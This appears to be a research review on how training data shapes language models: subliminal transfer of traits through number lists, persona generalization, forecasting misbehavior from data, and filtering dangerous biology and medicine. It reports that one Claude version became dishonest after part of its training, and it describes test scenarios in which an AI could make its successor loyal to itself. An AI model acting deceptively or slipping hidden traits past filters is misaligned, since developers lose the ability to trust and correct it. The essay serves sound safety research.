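The models did worst when the functions they had to identify were unnamed in the training data. Each example used one of two functions, and the model then had to identify both. It beat the researchers' baseline but was usually wrong. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, since that would take much more complex reasoning.

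Bigger models did better. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a similar difference with a task about fictitious chatbots. After learning descriptions of the chatbots, GPT-4o could infer which of them had produced some sample answers. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so I expect current models to infer more, but neither paper can show how much more.

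### Harmless answers that change a persona

A model can also draw conclusions about what kind of speaker it should be. Betley and colleagues called this "weird generalization" in a December 2025 paper. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) summarises one of their results, in which a model trained to answer with nineteenth-century bird names then acted as if it came from that century in general. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on individually harmless facts about a person, and it took on the persona that the facts together suggested.

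A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the chance that the speaker is a particular person starts at one in a million, and each training answer is four times as likely from that person as from anyone else. Then

odds after n answers = starting odds × 4ⁿ

After 10 answers the odds are about even, and after 15 they are about a thousand to one in favor. Real answers provide overlapping evidence, so the odds would rise more slowly, and nobody claims that a model does this calculation. But on its own, each answer at most quadruples a tiny probability, so a reviewer who checks the answers one at a time has no reason to reject any of them.

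Terry's experiment shows that the effect is hard to predict. He trained two copies of a Qwen model on about 100 answers each to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. He then asked both copies and the original model to rate their support for various policies and parties from 0 to 9.

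Both copies changed in mostly the same way. They supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, and abortion, usually a liberal one, more than the original did. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1. When Terry asked for reasons, one copy argued for the 1 in one reply and stated in another that it had meant 9. Some replies were gibberish.

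Some of this is probably noise. Terry suggests that the training may have damaged the models' coherence, or taught them to state opinions where the original model would have denied having any. He did not train a third copy on an unrelated topic, such as favorite fruits, which might have shown whether sport mattered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models associate sports teams with politics, but better evidence that harmless data can have political effects that even its writer does not foresee.

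### A preference that passes through numbers

Bird names and biographical facts at least mean something. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It has four steps:

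1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% in the best case with the model's default prompt. No word filter could have prevented this, because the training data contained no words from the teacher.

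The effect depended heavily on the student's system prompt. The table shows the highest share of answers that mentioned wolves for each combination of prompts.

| Prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

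Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way to pass on a trait, which is true if the prompt changes between training and use. A company that trains and runs its model with the same prompt would not have that protection, and the effect can then be as strong as the 97.9% result.

Researchers disagree about a second condition, whether the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect from full training, in three models. But in October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred the trait with full training in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using a much smaller model. LoRA evidently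 helps but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that images can carry traits too, as a preference passed through an unrelated task with pictures of numbers.

The biased teacher passes on its preference partly through how often it uses each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then drew numbers at random to match them. The resulting lists had no order or pattern left, yet they still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the small Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in a larger model, OLMo. So the instruction to love an animal slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and in some models this change is most of the signal. Earlier experiments on larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order must matter more in those models.

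### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about student models that start as exact copies of their teacher. A model with two adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrates the argument. Its preference for wolves is 3w₁ + 4w₂, and its output on the number task is 2w₁ + w₂.

First, the teacher is trained to like wolves. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on that liking. If w₁ rises by 0.3 and w₂ by 0.4, the liking rises by 2.5. The teacher's output on the number task also rises, by 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 1, although nobody intended this.

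The student, which still has the old weights, now learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, with a gap of 1 to close. Training moves each weight in proportion to its influence on the number task, so with a step size of 0.1 the first weight rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.1. The student's liking for wolves rises by 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1, which is 40% of the teacher's increase, even though the student received no information about wolves.

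This was no accident of the numbers. Multiply the student's two changes by the teacher's and add the results, and you always get

step size × (gap in output)²

Here that is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.1. A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher's trait, and moves it partly towards that trait if their outputs differ at all. The argument holds only if the two models start with the same weights, because the same weight has a different effect in a different network. If the student's weights affected its numbers and its liking for wolves in some other way, training it to match the teacher's outputs could move that liking in either direction.

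The theorem covers only a very small first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps have no such guarantee, and that a teacher that has moved far from the common starting point may pass on a smaller share of its change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) concludes from small image networks that the helpful direction persists in practice.

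Starting the teacher and student from the same weights also turned out to help greatly without being strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued in August that it was necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia that differed in starting weights, the order of pretraining text, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student showed a stronger preference for the animal than every student in a comparison group whose teacher had no preference.

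| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

When both differ, the typical gain is so small that only a large experiment could detect it, although one student gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different models also tended to need long training that made the student worse at language in general. These results are consistent with the test in which a model built on GPT-OSS did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship.

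The result changes with another training method that developers increasingly use. The student writes a text, the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word at each point, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. Tang and colleagues taught the teacher to prefer bears and removed texts that mentioned them. The preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students built on the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. The teacher gave words for bears a higher probability, and the transfer fell sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the comparison. Much of the signal was therefore in the probabilities for animal names, which a data filter that reads only the text would miss.

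### Filtering by predicted effect

Studies in 2026 also found that harmful training data can pass safety screening. One response is to predict how the data will change the model rather than judge whether each text is acceptable. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that estimates how likely a training set is to make a given model, for example, more deceptive or more inclined to flatter its users.

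They built a test from 17 models, 32 training sets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. The question was always whether training would make the misbehavior clearly more common than harmless training would. Leading language models were poor at this when simply asked, with AUC scores between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. (AUC is the measure from the X-ray study.)

Chen and colleagues then split the task between a language model and a simple statistical formula. The language model inspects the data and writes a report, which the system uses to score how consistently the data push towards the misbehavior and how broadly they push towards misbehavior in general. The formula combines these two scores with how common that misbehavior usually is after training and how prone the model to be trained already is to it. This method reached 0.80.

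The system was right 69.7% of the time on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, which is a real improvement but not enough to rely on. In the original test, only about 22% of cases were harmful. If the system is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, then out of 100 cases from that test it would catch 15 of the 22 harmful ones and raise 24 false alarms, so about three in five of its warnings would be wrong.

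The researchers also used the forecasts to clean data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, all of which had passed content moderation. A classifier given the forecast removed suspicious conversations, and the researchers trained four models on the rest. On multiple-choice questions, training on the data filtered this way added the least misbehavior for all four models, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. Comparisons with deleting the same number of conversations at random gave mixed results, so it is doubtful how much the forecast contributed.

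In a more realistic audit, where another AI held long conversations with GPT-4.1, the gain was small:

| Treatment of the training data | Increase in misbehavior score |
|---|---|
| Filter with forecasts | 0.09 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.12 |
| No filter | 0.13 |
| Random half deleted | 0.21 |

The margin of error for the forecast filter overlaps with that for no filter at all, so Chen and colleagues call the benefit unclear.

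A deeper limit is that the method predicts effects by reading the data, so the data must contain readable signs of them. A report on 10,000 lists of numbers is very unlikely to mention wolves. The test did not include such data, and I see no reason to think the system would handle it.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, approach prediction from the other end, by measuring a trained model on one subject to learn how it will behave on others. They trained five models on unsafe medical advice, for example, and then asked about do-it-yourself repairs. (An ordinary filter might well have removed such data.) Across models and training settings, the two rates of unsafe answers followed roughly the same line:

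z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how readily the behavior spreads. Common safeguards, such as weaker or shorter training, moved a model along the line, which means they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of everything.

The slope did change with the part of the network that the researchers trained. For medical advice and repairs, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. With an invented α of −0.5 and a model that gives unsafe medical answers 97.7% of the time, the first slope predicts 78% unsafe answers about repairs and the second predicts 59%. Choosing which layers to train is useful for a developer who wants a narrow skill without its side effects, but flattery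 spread just as easily whichever layers the researchers trained.

Developers can also wait until training material causes a problem and then remove it. Anthropic found that part of Claude Opus 4.7's training, which covered business skills and dealing with hostile agents, contributed to dishonesty, so it left that part out when it trained the next version. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new version was more honest but did somewhat worse in adversarial situations, probably because of the omission.

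### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all these experiments used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on one narrow set of data. The filters for C4 and GPT-3 worked on pretraining data, of which a few thousand documents are a tiny part. The three effects differ in how much they carry over to pretraining.

Persona changes probably carry over least to pretraining. Many models already have old bird books in their pretraining data but don't talk like Victorians, because the same data contain billions of modern pages. The effect seems to need a last stage of training in which all the answers suggest the same persona. Some post-training is like this, so developers should worry about the effect there.

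Subliminal learning also looks like a problem mainly for post-training. A model at the start of pretraining is not a copy of any teacher, and it seems to learn little from one. Tang and colleagues tested students taken from different points in Pythia's pretraining. With the method based on word probabilities, students taken after 2,000 of the 143,000 steps acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with a strong preference. With lists of numbers, the transfer stayed weak until late in pretraining and then rose sharply. But these were small models and the preferences were for animals, and nobody has shown that a political slant would behave the same way.

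Inference from scattered facts is the hardest to judge. Treutlein and colleagues note that real pretraining data are messier than thousands of similar statements about one city, and that most documents are irrelevant to any given secret. But the data are also more varied, which may help a model generalize. I suspect the outcome depends on the fact. An event that shook a country leaves traces in thousands of pages about other things, so a capable model would probably detect that something is missing if a developer deleted only the pages that name the event. A long technical procedure in which every step must be right leaves far fewer traces, and the failures on the harder tasks suggest that a model would not easily reconstruct it.

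## Where filtering works: removing biology and medical knowledge

Developers may be able to keep a model from learning a technical procedure by deleting the documents that describe it from the training data. Researchers have tested this on biology that could help someone build a weapon and on ordinary medicine. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that data filters can work.

### A filter for dangerous biology

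For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

The filter had two stages. First, a word list of 6,178 technical terms picked out every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A language model had collected the terms from 15,231 papers on risky biology. In tests, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but it included words as common as "coronaviruses", and about half of what it flagged was harmless. In the second stage, a classifier selected which flagged documents to delete. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

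The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they kept only questions that three other models could not answer correctly from the options alone. In a second test, the model never saw the options together, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

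| Filter | Biology, options shown together | Biology, options rated singly | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Word list only, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

After filtering, the models did no better than guessing when they rated each answer option separately. They kept about half of their advantage over guessing when they saw the options together, possibly because a model can learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Their scores on general knowledge fell by less than two points.

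### Retraining the model or supplying the missing text

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers about risky biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods. Training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo one of the earlier methods, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

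The retraining took 17 hours on two processors, so computing costs would not stop a determined attacker. The researchers think good training material is harder to get than computing power. The team that made the WMDP papers and questions spent over $200,000 on them.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from summaries of biology papers, when the prompt included the summary containing the answer. A chatbot with web search could find such a passage, so filtering does little to keep it from using facts that are easy to look up. A post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects fixed this weakness when added to filtering, but no defence held up when the model was both retrained and given such a passage.

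The researchers also tried to replace the deleted facts with false ones. They had a language model write incorrect versions of the biology papers and added these to the training data. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The false papers may still have made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Filtering single tokens

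A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes their harmless parts, and it misses short unwanted passages in the documents it keeps. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects that their models were too small to learn.

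Their classifier scores each token using the words before and after it, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. Training then either keeps the medical tokens as context without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a placeholder. Such a filter could remove the malaria symptoms from a travel article but keep the account of the journey.

Filtering tokens damaged biology knowledge less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine. In a free-response answer, one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

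### What a compute slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report that token filtering caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. The more compute a developer spends, the better the model predicts text, and its loss falls along a fairly regular curve. Rathi and Radford drew this curve for models trained on unfiltered text. They then measured a filtered model's loss on medical text and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

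slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

A slowdown of 1 means the filter had no effect. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford increased the training text in step with the model, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters, and a 30-fold difference to about 5.5-fold. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the measured range.

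The slowdown grew with model size. Larger filtered models still got better at medicine, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

Filtering also worked with imperfect labels, though less well. The best classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added random errors, the slowdown shrank quickly. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more text. This removes nearly all the medical text and some harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, which are easier to get, was almost as good as one trained on token labels.

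### How quickly a filtered model can relearn medicine

The slowdown applies to learning from filtered text, but an attacker can retrain the model directly on medical papers. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this on models with up to 1 billion parameters, counting how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The largest model needed 100,000 tokens (about the length of a novel) after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering.

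These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas the biology questions required particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's result is still a reason not to treat a large slowdown as strong protection.

They also used the deleted documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, adding one step of this training after every 50 ordinary steps. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The added training also reduced biology performance slightly more than filtering alone.

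### When the target is an attitude

*Alignment Pretraining* used models of the same size and design as *Deep Ignorance*, but targeted how a model expects an AI to behave. The researchers had a language model write 4,174 questions in which an AI can choose a safe or an unsafe action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Keeping that discussion but adding invented documents in which AI systems choose the safe action, often after considering the unsafe one, lowered the rate to 9%. The added documents made up only about 1% of the text.

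The researchers also combined the two measures. The table shows how often the post-trained models chose the unsafe action on questions for which nobody had written matching documents.

| Training data | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless | Given no role |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 31.3% | 29.2% |
| AI discussion removed | 23.1% | 24.6% |
| Good examples added | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| Both | 5.9% | 12.8% |

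Once the good examples were present, filtering lowered the rate by about one point in one setting and raised it by three in the other. Missed documents probably don't explain this result, because the filter was very broad. The researchers designed it to catch all 230 of their sample documents about hostile AI and similar beings, and it also deleted a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

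Adding stories about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining also made the model safer after post-training than leaving the data alone did (14.5% against 31.3% in the first setting), a result similar to that of the 4chan experiment. But when the researchers added such stories only near the end of pretraining, the rate rose to 38%. The tests are simple, and the researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

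### Why attitudes may be harder to delete

The *Deep Ignorance* researchers propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, and fails for tendencies such as toxicity. They also retrained the models that Maini and colleagues built for *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

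Neither source discusses racial prejudice or political slant. Extending the distinction to these biases is an inference, because no experiment has filtered knowledge and prejudice in the same way and compared the results. But several findings from other cases suggest that the distinction applies.

Specialist knowledge has its own vocabulary, so two technical terms were enough to pick out most documents on risky biology. A paragraph can degrade a group in everyday words, which a word list can miss. C4's word list, for example, did not keep T5 from learning hidden stereotypes about dialect speakers.

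Accurate text can also teach a stereotype. Suppose 85% of a country's nurses are women and its newspapers report on them accurately. Of 1,000 articles about a nurse, about 850 will describe a woman. None of the articles is prejudiced, but a model trained on them will expect a nurse to be a woman. To remove that expectation by deleting articles, the developer would have to discard 700 accurate ones about female nurses, leaving 150 about each sex. The developer would then be deciding what picture of society the model should learn, rather than filtering out unacceptable text.

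Losing a few documents also matters more for learning a procedure than for learning an attitude. Someone who lacks one step of a laboratory procedure may be unable to complete it, but if a developer deletes a random half of the articles about nurses, 85% of the remaining ones still describe women. A model may even pick up a bias without any text about the group. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a bias being passed on through training examples after two filters had removed every reference to that group.

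People also agree more about what counts as medicine than about what counts as offensive. Rathi and Radford's document classifier scored 0.94, where 1 means it finds every medical document and flags nothing else. The two students who judged web sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed only moderately. The comparison is rough because it sets a classifier's accuracy against agreement between two people, and medicine also has unclear borders, especially with biology.

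Ignorance of medicine and ignorance of insults also affect later training differently. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They think the unfamiliar medical words made the questions easier to recognise. Insults usually consist of familiar words, so a model needs examples to recognise what those words mean together.

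If this explanation is right, filtering works better for some kinds of censorship than for removing prejudice. An event that censors want to hide has names, dates and places that a filter can search for, much as it searches for the names of viruses. If the event is obscure and the training data contains few other traces of it, it could disappear from what the model learns.

### What would count against this explanation

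Some evidence shows that deletion alone can change a model's attitudes. On the questions without matching documents, removing discussion of AI cut unsafe choices from 40% to 22% before post-training. Trhlik and colleagues reduced stereotypes in very small models by deleting toxic sentences. Having a language model rewrite those sentences politely hardly weakened the stereotypes, perhaps because the rewriting introduced new biases. They acknowledge that their tests compare pairs of sentences and are weak evidence of how a model behaves in a real task. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to character traits and other "fuzzy" qualities.

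Researchers could test this explanation directly by training models of several sizes with a token filter for one stereotype, such as the belief that speakers of a dialect are unintelligent. They would then use matched texts in two dialects to look for the hidden form of the stereotype, and retrain the models on ordinary web pages. The explanation would be wrong if the hidden stereotype disappeared, did not return after retraining, and weakened further as the models grew, without damage to their understanding of the dialect. The explanation would also be weaker if much larger models recovered the deleted biology from the remaining documents, because knowledge would then be nearly as hard to remove as attitudes.
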